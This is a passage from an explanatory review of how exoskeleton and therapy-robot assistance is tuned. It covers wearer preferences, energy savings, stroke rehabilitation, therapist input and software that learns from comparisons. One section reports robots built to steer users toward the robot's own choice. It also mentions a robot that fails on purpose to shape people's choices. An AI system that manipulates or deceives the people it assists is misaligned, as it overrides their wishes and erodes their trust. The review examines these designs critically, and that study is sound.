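Many participants disliked the help at first and thought the torque was too high, but by the end they were more comfortable with it. The researchers did not measure preferences formally, but their observation fits the Michigan experiment, in which newcomers asked for more torque as they gained experience.

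A first-day preference reflects fairly well how the device feels that day, but it poorly predicts what the wearer will want after two hours of walking. If software saved that preference and never asked again, the wearer might never get used to a higher torque, and the low setting would seem to suit them. Energy measurements have the same problem, because an algorithm that looked for the most efficient torque on the first day would have found a lower one than a trained wearer could use. In the group that had continuous tuning, the best peak torque was still rising after five days.

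Novices often cannot tolerate high torque, so starting there is not an obvious remedy. A device could start near the wearer's chosen setting, raise the torque gradually and prompt the wearer to choose again after a few hours of use.

### What the help is worth in money

A person deciding whether to buy an exoskeleton weighs the help it gives against its bulk, noise and discomfort. Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this tradeoff in dollars in *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*. Sixteen healthy people bid the amount they wanted to be paid to walk uphill for the next two minutes. The lowest bidder walked and was paid the second-lowest bid, while a participant who lost the auction rested.

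This rule makes it sensible to bid honestly. Suppose a participant would walk for as little as 75 cents and the lowest rival bid is 90. If they bid 75, they win and receive 90 cents. If they bid a dollar, they lose the auction and the 15 cents of profit. If the rival bid were 60 cents, a bid of 50 would win, but the participant would have to walk for 60 cents, which is less than the effort is worth to them. The researchers told participants that the rivals were people in other places, but the rivals were software.

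Without the exoskeleton, people wanted an average of $58.50 an hour. Wearing it switched off raised that by $18.60, and the motors' help by itself was worth about $19.80. Wearing it with the motors on was worth $3.40 an hour more than not wearing it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The three figures don't add up exactly because only ten people had data for the switched-off device.

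Nine of the 16 people clearly gained from the powered device, by an average of $16.30 an hour, and four clearly lost. All 16 were new to it, so these values reflect first-day use and might rise with training, as the energy savings do.

### What wearers might be choosing for

Comfort is the best-documented alternative to energy use as a goal for tuning exoskeletons. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, tuned a hip exoskeleton for both at once. Three people each walked with the device on 24 settings, rating their comfort from 1 to 5 while the researchers measured their breathing to estimate energy use. Software then looked for settings where neither comfort nor energy use could be improved without worsening the other.

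One novice was most comfortable with the device switched off and most efficient with hip flexion assistance near its maximum. For this person, the search reduced three settings to effectively one, which traded comfort against efficiency. The other novice also found low torque the most comfortable. The third person had worn the device before and found high torque both comfortable and efficient. Three people are too few to show that experience caused the difference, but it is what one would expect if the conflict between comfort and energy fades with training.

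Predictability may matter as well. Participants in the study by Schäfer and colleagues agreed most closely on when the torque should switch from pushing the thigh back to pulling it forward. A badly timed switch works against the leg, so wearers probably feel it more easily than a shift in the peak. Wearers may also avoid strong help because they fear losing their balance. *More isn't always better* (2026), a study of ten healthy adults, found that higher ankle torque did not consistently improve balance.

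None of these experiments shows how much each motive matters. A researcher could test this by offering people two settings with the same comfort rating that require different amounts of energy from the wearer, then two that require the same energy but differ in comfort. If people had no preference between the first two but consistently chose the more comfortable of the second two, comfort would be the better explanation.

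Energy use is a good standard for judging an exoskeleton worn by someone who walks all day. For a person who uses 300 watts while walking, a 14% saving over four hours comes to about 145 kilocalories, which might matter to a postal worker even if they could not feel the difference over any two minutes. Energy use is a poor standard for someone who walks for exercise, has a strap that hurts, or wants to get somewhere quickly. A faster pace can raise energy use per minute while saving time, which is why *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* tuned ankle devices for older adults on both speed and energy.

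Neither preference nor metabolic rate can replace the other. Measuring energy use can reveal a benefit that the wearer will not notice until later, but it can miss discomfort that the wearer would report if asked. If a person has trained with the device, knows how much energy each setting saves and still chooses a less efficient one, there is good reason to respect that choice, as long as they give up only some energy.

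### Walking after a stroke

The participants in the experiments on preferences, noticing and money were healthy, with average ages of about 21 to 26 where reported. People with weakness on one side after a stroke have much more to gain, because they use 60% more energy to walk than people with a healthy gait, according to the University of Utah's *U engineers demonstrate lightweight exoskeleton that helps stroke survivors walk* (2026).

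In February 2026, the Utah researchers published *Portable Hip Exoskeleton Improves Walking Economy for Stroke Survivors*, which provides the first evidence that a portable hip device can reduce the energy stroke survivors use to walk. *This Battery-Powered Partial Exoskeleton Cuts the Energy Cost of Walking* gives the saving as 18%. If healthy walking takes 100 units of energy and walking after a stroke takes 160, an 18% saving brings the 160 down to about 131, removing roughly half of the excess.

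An 18% energy saving is below the average threshold for noticing one, 22.7%, but that threshold comes from healthy young adults walking on a treadmill. A stroke survivor might notice that the weak leg swings more easily, whether or not they notice the energy saving.

Changes in walking speed are easier to see than energy savings. In *Bilateral hip exoskeleton assistance enables faster walking*, Livolsi, Conti and colleagues (2025) found that six people with long-standing effects of stroke chose to walk 20% faster with a hip exoskeleton. Ankle devices have had less consistent results. *Effects of Bilateral Assistance for Hemiparetic Gait Post-Stroke* attributes this partly to people being unable to make full use of the help. Generic assistance profiles tuned on healthy walkers would not reveal this problem.

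Saving energy may also conflict with recovery here. The Utah device takes over almost 30% of the hip joints' work. If the 18% energy saving applies to every metre, the wearer could walk about 22% further on the same energy, but their hips would still do about 15% less work in total (0.7 × 1.22 ≈ 0.85). They would have to walk about 43% further for their hips to do as much work as without the device. More steps might help recovery more than harder ones, but that can't be determined by measuring energy use.

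One participant's husband told the University of Utah, "The more we used it, the better she was when she wasn't using it." He was describing a therapeutic benefit, but this is one family's impression, and the 18% figure applies to walking with the device on.

Evidence from training programmes is mixed. An October 2026 review, *Effects of wearable lower-limb robotic exoskeleton–assisted gait training*, found fairly consistent gains in leg movement and balance after a stroke, but less certain gains in walking speed and everyday activities. In a randomised trial published a month earlier, *Effects of Knee-Powered Exoskeleton-Assisted Gait Training on Walking Function and Symmetry*, 17 people added training with a powered knee device to their usual therapy and 7 did not. The device users walked better afterwards, but the trial did not show that they improved more than the others.

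## Software that learns which exoskeleton setting a wearer prefers

A person can tune the strength and timing of an exoskeleton's push by hand, but some torque profiles depend on six numbers, and few people could search that many combinations while walking on a treadmill. With *preference learning*, the wearer only has to walk with setting A, then with setting B, and say which felt better. From these answers, software estimates how much the wearer would like untried settings and uses the estimates to choose the next pair.

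### What ten answers reveal

The method assumes that every setting has a *utility*, a number for how much this wearer likes it. The wearer never has to state the number. The software infers it from choices, which are noisy, because people sometimes pick the setting they like less, especially when the two feel alike. A common model of this noise is the logistic formula:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of A − utility of B))

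If settings A and B have equal utility, the wearer has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If the wearer chooses A in seven of ten comparisons, the estimated probability of choosing A is 0.7, which corresponds to a utility gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

Ten answers are still weak evidence. Suppose the software starts with three possibilities and considers them equally likely: the wearer likes A more by 0.85, likes both the same, or likes B more by 0.85. The chance of choosing A is then 70%, 50% or 30%. After each answer, the software multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance it gave to that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

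| | Likes A more | Likes both the same | Likes B more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one choice of A | 47% | 33% | 20% |
| After seven choices of A and three of B | 68% | 30% | 2% |

Even after ten comparisons, there is a 30% chance that the wearer has no preference.

The formula uses only the difference between two utilities, so adding 5 to both does not change its result. Comparisons between powered settings therefore cannot show whether the wearer would prefer no help. One of the options has to be the device switched off to show that.

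Real software tracks hundreds of settings, far more than anyone could try. It usually assumes that similar settings have similar utilities, so an answer about 10 N m also changes the estimate for 11 N m. A *Gaussian process*, the usual statistical model for this, gives each setting an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty, which is narrower near settings the wearer has tried.

The software then needs a rule for choosing the next pair. Suppose it estimates the utility of 8 N m at 0.6 ± 0.1 and that of 12 N m at 0.4 ± 0.3. If it always chose the highest estimate, it would never test whether 12 N m is better. One common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest score. With a multiple of 2, 8 N m scores 0.8 and 12 N m scores 1.0, so the wearer tries 12 N m. With a multiple of 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.55, so the wearer stays with 8 N m.

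### Early systems

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) introduced the program CoSpar in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. CoSpar chooses settings for Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that walks for people who have limited use of their legs. It draws a random set of utilities for the settings, consistent with the wearer's answers so far, and has the wearer try the setting with the highest utility. The wearer therefore mostly tries settings that could plausibly be the favourite.

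After each walk, the wearer says whether they liked it more or less than the last one. They can also suggest a change, such as a longer step. CoSpar records the suggestion as if the wearer had compared the two settings and preferred the suggested one, though it can give this less weight than a real comparison. In simulations of 100 wearers, suggestions always sped up the search for the preferred setting. Three people then used CoSpar to tune their step length over 20 walks, and ended up preferring similar but different lengths.

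In one simulation, the researchers replaced the wearer with a rule that always chose the step length that used less energy, and CoSpar found the one that used the least. Such software will find the setting that best fits the wearer's answers, whether those reflect comfort, energy use or a wish to finish early.

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to many gait features by searching the possible settings along one line at a time.

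In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) tuned four settings with the help of earlier wearers' choices. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on profiles that earlier users had liked, and a neural network trained on those users' data ranked them. The wearer then compared a new profile with their previous choice. The earlier data helps the network make good early suggestions for similar wearers, but someone who walks very differently, for example after a stroke, might get poor ones at first.

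### Twelve comparisons with a hip exoskeleton

More recent work has tried to learn preferences from fewer answers. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) tested a hip exoskeleton on eight healthy adults with an average age of 27. The software generated 40 random torque profiles, each defined by six numbers. After ten minutes to get used to the device, each person made 12 comparisons, walking for 20 seconds with each profile and 5 seconds without assistance between the two.

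Whether 12 answers are enough depends on how different the profiles feel. If every answer were reliable and halved the number of candidates, finding the best of 40 would take about 5.3 answers, because 2 to the power of 5.3 is 40. Unreliable answers carry less information. The table gives the minimum number needed on average, according to information theory:

| Utility gap within each pair | Wearer picks the better setting | Comparisons needed, at least |
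|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% of the time | 183 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 45 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 19 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 10 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 7 to 8 |

Twelve comparisons could therefore identify the best profile only if people answered correctly almost 90% of the time. Finding a good profile takes fewer.

Ramella and colleagues checked the results by having people compare their learned profile with altered versions of it. Most people consistently chose their own. But when the researchers altered how quickly the torque rose to its peak, four of the eight did not, so they may not have noticed that feature much. People also tended to choose profiles in which the motors worked against the leg less. The study did not measure energy use.

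The software assumed that utility was a weighted sum of the six numbers. If a later peak was better, the latest possible peak therefore had to be best, so the software could not represent someone who preferred a peak in the middle of the range. All eight people ended up with a setting in which the backward push on the thigh peaked near the earliest moment allowed. They may have liked an early push, or the formula may have favoured the edge of the range.

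### Six numbers in twenty minutes

The August 2026 study *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* used a Gaussian process, which can represent a favourite setting in the middle of the range. It tuned six numbers that define a hip torque profile over 20 comparisons, choosing settings with the rule that adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimate. In each pair, one setting is chosen with a larger multiple, to explore, and the other with a smaller one, to stay close to what the wearer already seems to like. In the earlier example, the wearer would compare 12 N m with 8 N m. If the wearer has no preference, the software records one vote for each setting, which leaves the estimates unchanged but reduces the uncertainty.

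Five healthy adults aged 23 to 27, all familiar with the exoskeleton, tuned it at three walking speeds in sessions of about 21 minutes. Afterwards, they chose the learned profile over a random one 90.7% of the time. A random profile is a weak comparison, and they chose the learned profile less often when the random one was similar to it.

Only two or three people took part in the tests of the profiles' physiological effects. On the treadmill, their metabolic rate was 8.6%, 9.3% and 13.0% lower than without the exoskeleton at the slow, medium and fast speeds. On an 800-metre outdoor walk, it was 4.5% lower. The larger reductions in the abstract, 14.5% to 15.4%, are relative to wearing the 3.8 kg device switched off.

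In two people, random profiles also led to about 20% more peak muscle activity than the preferred profiles the software had learned. This suggests that the help healthy walkers prefer saves them effort. In a therapy session, the same result would be a concern, because the patient may have picked the setting that makes their muscles work least.

### Preferences that change with speed, load and tiredness

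The setting a wearer prefers when walking slowly may not suit a brisk walk, and learning their preferences from scratch for every condition would be tedious. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, proposed a model that uses a wearer's answers in one condition to estimate their preferences in similar ones. Answers given at 1.5 metres per second affect the estimate considerably at 1.25 and less at 1.0.

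Nine healthy adults took part in two experiments, six in each. In the first, they tried 101 ankle profiles at each of three walking speeds. In the second, they tried 26 elbow profiles in each of five conditions that combined different weights with up to 30 tiring curls beforehand. They rated each profile as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable and compared it with the one before.

The researchers then gave the software only some of each person's answers and tested how well it reproduced the preferences they had estimated from all the answers. After five profiles per condition, the correlation for the ankle was 0.72 with sharing and 0.64 when the software learned each condition separately. For the elbow, it was 0.53 with sharing and 0.48 without. Without sharing, people would have needed to try about eight ankle profiles or six elbow profiles per condition to match the correlations that the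 software reached with sharing after five.

The benefit depends on the conditions being similar. In simulations where preferences in one condition were largely unrelated to those in another, sharing made the estimates worse. Sharing was also slightly worse for the real participants when there were 20 elbow profiles per condition. The analysis was done after the experiments, so nobody has yet worn a device with settings chosen this way.

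After the tiring curls, people preferred higher elbow torque that started earlier in the lift. They may have wanted more help because they were tired, but nobody measured their fatigue. The conditions without curls always came first, so the change could also come from an hour of getting used to the device. Baek and colleagues suggest that feeling a strong push at a bad moment may also have put some people off strong pushes in general.

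The experiment also required people who preferred a profile they had rated lower to answer again until their preference and ratings agreed. This made the records more consistent, but it hid contradictions that might have shown how firm the preferences were.

### Controllers written by language models

The systems described so far adjust the numbers in a controller that engineers wrote. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models write the controller itself. The models receive a description of the task and the hardware of an elbow exoskeleton, then write code that sets the motor torque from moment to moment. Separate software caps the torque at 9 N m and limits how fast it can change. After each trial, the models receive the wearer's comments, his muscle activity and a record of whether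 he completed the task, then keep or revise the code.

A wearer's comments can show what to change, which a choice between settings A and B cannot. For example, a wearer might say that the assistance starts abruptly and gets in the way when the arm comes down.

The only participant was a healthy 20-year-old man. He curled a 2 kg dumbbell, lifted a 2 kg box onto a table and carried a 17.5 kg bag of water. Across the three tasks, his biceps activity was 29.4% lower than without the exoskeleton, and his triceps activity was 35.2% lower. The first controllers from three of the five models resisted him so much when he lowered the dumbbell that he could not finish three curls. After one revision, he completed every task with every model, though he was still highly dissatisfied with those three models' help with curling the dumbbell and carrying the water bag.

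The system was meant to reduce muscle activity, but the wearer sometimes preferred a setting that reduced it less. With the first dumbbell controller from one of the GPT models, biceps activity fell by 33.0% and triceps activity by 39.2%, but the wearer found the help abrupt and too strong. The model then reduced the help and he was satisfied, although the reductions in biceps and triceps activity were now 32.7% and 20.6%.

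That measure is average muscle activity, which the system is designed to reduce as long as the wearer completes the task. This suits someone who lifts boxes all day, but it could defeat the purpose of therapy, because an exoskeleton that bent a patient's limp arm for them would get a perfect score with no muscle activity. The controllers also worked badly when something unexpected happened. When the man dropped the water bag partway through, the exoskeleton kept pulling his arms up.

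### Why more answers don't help

The August 2026 study suggests combining patients' answers with clinicians' evaluations to tune therapy devices, "maximizing the effectiveness of rehabilitation training". Patients' answers can help make a device comfortable, but an answer given after 20 seconds of walking contains no information about what the patient will be able to do without the device weeks later.

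Suppose the software also has to estimate whether strong help will slow a stroke patient's recovery, and it starts at 50% for each possibility. The patient compares strong and weak help ten times and chooses strong help seven times. If strong help feels equally good whether or not it slows recovery, each answer is equally likely under both possibilities. To update its estimates, the software multiplies both by the same number and rescales them, so they stay at 50% however many comparisons the patient makes.

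Patients' answers would be informative only if something they could feel during the comparison predicted their later ability, and the evidence on this is discouraging. For example, the driving learner who felt no better with steering help was sure, once the help was gone, that they had improved.

Even the immediate effects can conflict with preference. In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026) studied nine people who had had a stroke, typically nine years earlier. The participants wore a device that electrically stimulates the calf muscles, rather than an exoskeleton, to help the weak leg push off. They tried 25 combinations of timing and strength, for 30 seconds each, and said which of every two successive combinations felt safer, more comfortable and more helpful. Thirty-six clinicians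 answered the same questions from videos.

The researchers fitted models to the answers and to 20 measures of walking. The settings that were best for push-off gave a median gain of 0.068 newton-seconds per kilogram of body weight over unassisted walking. Push-off was 0.030 worse than with no stimulation at the patients' favourite settings, and unchanged at the clinicians' favourites. The models predicted that patients would like the best settings for walking less than an average setting. The clinicians' preferences also conflicted with the best settings for walking, though the clinicians had only seen videos.

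### Putting a floor under the wearer's choice

One repair is to let the software follow preference but penalise settings that let the muscles do too little:

score = preference − penalty for each point of muscle activity below the floor

Suppose the floor is 70% of the activity the patient shows without help, and each percentage point below it costs 0.04. With invented numbers for three levels of help:

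| Help (N m) | Preference | Muscle activity | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 75% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 55% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The patient likes 8 N m best, but the software chooses 5 N m. It requires a minimum level of effort, then follows the patient's preference among the settings that meet it. A rule that maximised effort would choose 2 N m.

None of the preference-learning systems described above has such a floor. Muscle activity would also be an imperfect signal for it, because a patient whose nervous system is tired can no longer drive the muscle as hard. Activity would then drop below the floor, and the software would reduce the help just when the patient needed it.

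Choe and colleagues tested the same idea with walking measures. Their software subtracts a penalty whenever a setting makes a measure worse than in unassisted walking. They scored preference so that 0 is an average setting and 1 is the patient's favourite. The median patient's setting scored 1.00 when the penalty covered one measure and 0.55 when it covered ten. The measures often conflicted, and fewer settings satisfied all of them.

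For one patient, the models predicted that the favourite setting would reduce peak knee torque by 15.8% compared with unassisted walking, while the compromise would raise it by 11.4%. These results all come from models of data the researchers had already collected. Nobody walked with the compromise settings, and there was no follow-up.

The floor also may not protect the patient's recovery. The software chose which measures to protect by how well they predicted the patient's own preferences, and these may not be the measures that matter for recovery. They also describe walking with the stimulation on, so a patient could stay above every floor for months and still walk no better without the device.

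### Testing without help, and asking again later

Another fix is to have the software optimize for unassisted ability as well as preference. Software can already balance two goals, as in the study that tuned a hip exoskeleton for both comfort and energy. But while a patient can compare 20 pairs of settings in about 20 minutes, it may take two weeks of training with one setting to see any change in what they can do alone. Trying four settings would take eight weeks, and a patient in the first months after a stroke would be recovering anyway, so the last setting could look best just because it came last. Nobody appears to have run a preference-learning system with this second objective.

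A smaller problem is that wearers' preferences can change with practice. In the experiment that the University of Michigan (2022) described, first-time wearers came to want more help, so answers from the first ten minutes go out of date. Comparisons made after practice would solve this. Software that asks again later could count older answers for less, for example by giving last week's answers half the weight of today's. Baek and colleagues recommend discounting older answers but did not test it.

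Even with practice, wearers' answers about which setting they prefer do not show how well a patient is recovering. Wanting more help over time may be fine for a healthy walker, but it could mean that a patient's muscles are doing less work.

Changing when the patient is asked could make more of a difference. A patient could train with one level of help on Monday and another on Wednesday, try the movement alone the day after each session, and then say which session had worked better. The answer would still be an opinion, and a good night's sleep could sway it, but it would be about moving without the robot. None of the systems in these studies collects this kind of answer.

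## Who sets the level of help

Therapists usually choose the settings of a therapy robot, but software or the patient can also choose them. Patients can choose during the exercise or by agreeing to a plan beforehand. They do part of a therapist's job when they train at two levels of help and then judge each level by what they can do alone the next day.

### Therapists who correct the robot by hand

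A therapist who only starts the robot and adjusts its settings has to judge the patient's movement by eye. Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Neurorehabilitation robotics*, argue that such therapists lose the information they would get through touch, and so cannot adjust the force on a limb from moment to moment.

*Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which patient and therapist each hold a robot arm of the same model. The patient traces a shape, such as a triangle, while the therapist's robot copies the movement as it happens. If the therapist pushes with more than 10 N, the software records a correction at that point in the movement.

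After every five repetitions, the software draws a new path for the patient's robot. Where the therapist made no correction, the path follows the average of the patient's own recent movements, so the robot hardly pulls. Where the therapist pushed towards the prescribed shape, the rule is:

new aim = old aim + (prescribed position − patient's average position)

Suppose a corner of the triangle lies 30 cm from the start, the robot aims at 26 cm and the patient's hand reaches 24 cm. After a correction, the robot adds the 6 cm between the hand and the corner to its aim, and so aims at 32 cm. It aims past the corner because it pulls softly, with 200 N for each metre between the hand and the point it aims at. If the hand still stopped at 24 cm, the pull would rise from 4 N to 16 N. When the therapist stops correcting, the path at that corner returns to the patient's own average and the extra pull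 disappears. The help therefore fades when the therapist judges that the patient no longer needs it, whereas Pneu-WREX's help fades at a fixed forgetting rate.

Two able-bodied lab members tested the system, one acting as the therapist and the other as a patient, with an elastic band holding back the patient's arm. Hou and colleagues compared it with two other robots. One pulled the hand towards the prescribed shape and used large forces when the hand was far away. The other passed the therapist's pushes straight to the patient, which made the movement less smooth. The new method kept forces low and the movement smooth. Software then learned to predict the therapist's corrections from the gap between the patient's average path and the prescribed shape. With a stronger band and no therapist, it brought the hand to the shape within ten rounds.

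Hou and colleagues call the patient's average path the patient's "motion preferences", but in this experiment an elastic band pulled the hand off course. A real patient's path would reflect both what they want and what they can manage. A therapist can consider the reason for a deviation before correcting it. The software that replaces the therapist has only the size and position of the deviation, so it would correct a weak patient and a bored one in the same way.

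The system also acts only on the hand, which *Therapist-Robot-Patient Physical Interaction is Worth a Thousand Words* criticises because the rest of the arm could end up in an unhealthy position. The paper describes an alternative in which the trainer can hold a virtual copy of the patient's arm at the elbow or wrist. When 32 healthy young adults tried this in pairs, trainees reached the target poses faster and more smoothly than when they copied the trainer on a screen, and trainers gave fewer spoken instructions.

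### What therapists notice and what they miss

Hasson and colleagues write that therapists adjust to a patient's mood, pain, fatigue and sense of challenge as well as to the movement itself. Several of these could resolve ambiguities in muscle signals. A patient who winces during a maximum push probably hasn't shown their full strength, and one who says they slept badly may tire in a way that doesn't show up in the ratio of torque to muscle activity.

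Therapists can also help one joint while resisting another, which a single setting for help cannot represent. Küçüktabak, Short and colleagues (2025), in *Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction for Gait Therapy*, put a therapist and a patient in separate leg exoskeletons and linked their hips and knees through simulated springs, so each could feel the other's movements. Eight people with long-standing effects of stroke walked this way on a treadmill. As the weak leg swung forward, the therapist on average resisted the hip while helping the knee, and the patient still supplied 58% of the torque at the knee.

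The weak leg's steps averaged 31.7 cm, compared with 23.0 cm when the therapist guided the legs by hand. Patients rated their exertion about the same in both sessions. The longer steps are an effect of the help and may not last without it. The researchers did not measure what patients could do afterwards.

Therapists are less consistent about robotic help than about other settings. In *Within- and between-therapist agreement on personalized parameters for robot-assisted gait therapy*, van Dellen, Aurich-Schuler and Labruyère (2023) had pairs of therapists from a team of five independently set up the Lokomat for the same children and teenagers, choosing settings for a moderate session and a vigorous one. On a robotic assistance scale from 40 to 200, half of the pairs differed by at least 15 points for the moderate session and at least 20 for the vigorous one. A quarter of pairs differed by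 at least 35 points for the vigorous session. For comparison, therapists cut assistance by 43 points on average to turn a moderate session into a vigorous one.

Pairs of therapists agreed more closely on treadmill speed and on how much body weight the harness carried than on robotic assistance. A child stumbles if the treadmill is too fast, but the effect of less robotic assistance depends on how the child responds, and the Lokomat's screen does not show the torque the robot applies. Therapists may also have disagreed partly because their aims differed, since one might want to build strength and another to let the child explore different ways of stepping.

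Clinicians may not be able to judge a patient's effort by touch and experience either. *Adjusting Assistance Commensurates with Patient Effort During Robot-Assisted Upper Limb Training*, a report on one person with a spinal cord injury, warns that effort may not be visible and that clinicians may tune a robot until the movement looks right. It recommends asking patients to rate their effort on a scale.

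Software trained to imitate a therapist reproduces these limits along with the skill. In *Learning Therapist Policy from Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction*, Snyder, Vianello and colleagues (2026) used the recordings of the eight linked patients to train a "synthetic therapist" that predicts the therapist's joint angles from the patient's last 150 milliseconds of movement. For patients left out of the training data, its average error was about 5 degrees. With the springs the therapist had used, that corresponds to a torque error of about 4 to 6 N m.

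The help depends on the gap between the therapist's joint angles and the patient's, which averaged less than 4 degrees after the researchers aligned their timing. The software's prediction error is therefore about as large as the typical gap it has to reproduce, although momentary gaps reached 25 degrees. Snyder and colleagues have run the software on an exoskeleton's live data but have not yet used it in therapy. All its training came from one therapist, and van Dellen and colleagues' results suggest that another therapist might have trained it differently.

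### A filter that passes or blocks each push

Software can also set the help without imitating anyone. Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2018), in *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance*, built a filter that checks the user's push 100 times a second and either lets it through or blocks it. Participants pushed a robot to move a cart on a screen, trying to swing a pendulum hanging from the cart upright and balance it there.

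The filter calculates a cost that rises the further the pendulum is from upright over the next short stretch of time. It then estimates how the user's push would change that cost:

effect of the push = ρ × (change in motion with the push − change in motion without it)

The factor ρ measures how much a small change in the current motion would add to the later cost. If extra leftward speed would lower the cost, ρ for leftward speed is negative, say −3. A push that adds 0.2 of leftward speed then has an effect of −0.6, and the filter lets it through. If a push's total effect over the time window is positive, the filter blocks it and the robot continues as if the user hadn't pushed. The filter accepts any strategy that helps because it compares the push with doing nothing rather than with its own plan.

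The share of pushes the filter blocked was too weak a running measure of people's skill for a therapist to set anyone's help from it. In simulations, the filter blocked almost none of a skilled user's pushes and about half of random ones. But among the 18 participants who used the filter, the correlation between the share of pushes blocked and their earlier success rate without it was −0.14, or −0.20 based on only the last ten unassisted attempts. Skill therefore explained 2% to 4% of the variation in blocking.

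The filter did slightly better as a training aid. Another ten participants practised without it, and the success rate across both groups rose from 14% to 28%, with no significant difference between them. The filter group reduced its error more. It also balanced the pendulum for longer in the final unassisted set, 0.99 seconds against 0.63, but that comparison treats hundreds of attempts by 28 people as if they were independent. An analysis that allowed for this found no reliable advantage in balance time.

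In a second mode, the filter replaces a blocked push with one the software calculates. In 100 simulated runs with random pushes as input, this mode balanced the pendulum every time. It could help someone who needs a task done, but their success would not be evidence of their ability. In a simplified model of running, the filter also overrode a capable simulated user about 20% of the time. The user and the filter had different target body heights, so blocked pushes can result from different goals as well as from a lack of skill.

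Koenig, Omlin and colleagues (2011) tried to control effort directly in *Controlling patient participation during robot-assisted gait training*. They measured how hard stroke patients worked in a walking robot from their heart rate and the torques between leg and machine, aiming to hold activity at a desired level, but someone still has to decide what that level should be.

### Steering the users who give way

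Robots can also try to change what the user wants. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) had 51 people use a joystick to direct a robot arm clearing two bottles from a table. Participants said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other one as the better choice.

One version of the robot always went for its own choice, and another followed the user. A third estimated how willing the user was to switch, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). It started by moving straight ahead, towards neither bottle in particular, and observed whether the user followed or kept pushing towards their own choice. It guided the user to its preferred bottle only if they seemed willing to switch. In the simplest case, where the robot's aim and the user's wishes are both clear, the estimate changes like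 this each time the user insists:

| Willingness to switch | Before | User insists once | User insists twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The robot gave in once it expected to lose more points by disagreeing further than it would gain from its own choice. The researchers gave the better bottle 11 points and the other 10, and deducted 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement. Insisting was therefore worthwhile only if the user was likely to give way within about three steps. Without the penalty, the robot would always override the user, so the size of the penalty reflects how much the designers think a user's wish should count.

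Of the 16 people who used this version, 12 switched to the robot's choice at least once in three attempts, and 9 switched on the last attempt. When the robot followed the user, 15 of 17 people kept to their own choice throughout. People trusted the robot that estimated their willingness more than the one that always overrode them. Trust in the estimating robot did not differ significantly from trust in the one that followed the user, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

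Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) report the same pattern in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, both when a person and a robot carry a table and when they navigate around each other. People lose nothing by giving up a choice between two bottles, but stroke patients who accept less help give up comfort and may fail more often, so they might lose more trust in the robot.

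A therapy robot built this way could reduce its help, see whether the patient objects, and restore it if they do. That would measure how readily a patient accepts less help, not how much they would benefit from it. Patients who are reluctant to complain would get the least help, including some who are exhausted.

Some methods of steering also depend on the user not knowing about them. The same overview describes a robot that sometimes fails on purpose to show people the consequences of their choices. A patient who learned that the robot had dropped their arm on purpose might think a later, real failure was also deliberate. Hasson and colleagues add that a robot's malfunction can also destroy the patient's trust in the therapist, even if the therapist is not to blame.

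### Choosing the help during the exercise

Patients who control the help directly don't need to be steered. In *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, Wilson (2022) describes autonomy as a combination of independence, choice, control and identity, and argues that a robot can reduce it by helping so much that people feel controlled or so little that they can't finish what they chose to do. Wilson cites a project in which designers with visual impairments rejected a guide robot that would approach people who seemed to need help, because they wanted to decide for themselves when to ask.

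Waiting for a request can also leave people without help. Wilson notes that they may be too shy to ask or unsure whether they are allowed to. A dial avoids the embarrassment, but participants in Collier and colleagues' experiment usually did not touch theirs. The starting position of a dial may therefore decide the level of help for many users, which gives the designer or therapist who chose it more influence than they might realise.

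When a robot arm fetches a drink, the user's judgement is hard to improve on, because they know what they want and can see whether they got it. Setting the difficulty of practice is harder because it requires predicting later ability. Patients can feel pain, boredom and tiredness but may not feel how much they are learning.

There is little evidence on how well people do when they manage their own practice. The glove wearers in Kottink and colleagues' trial chose how much to practise but not how hard. Their grip improved, but the trial can't show that the choice helped.

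A therapist could limit the dial to a range in which the patient still has to work, and let the patient choose within it. Küçüktabak and colleagues suggest something similar for their linked exoskeletons, with software that learns from the preferences of both therapist and patient. If the two disagreed, the software would still need a rule for whose preference counts more.

### Agreeing on less help in advance

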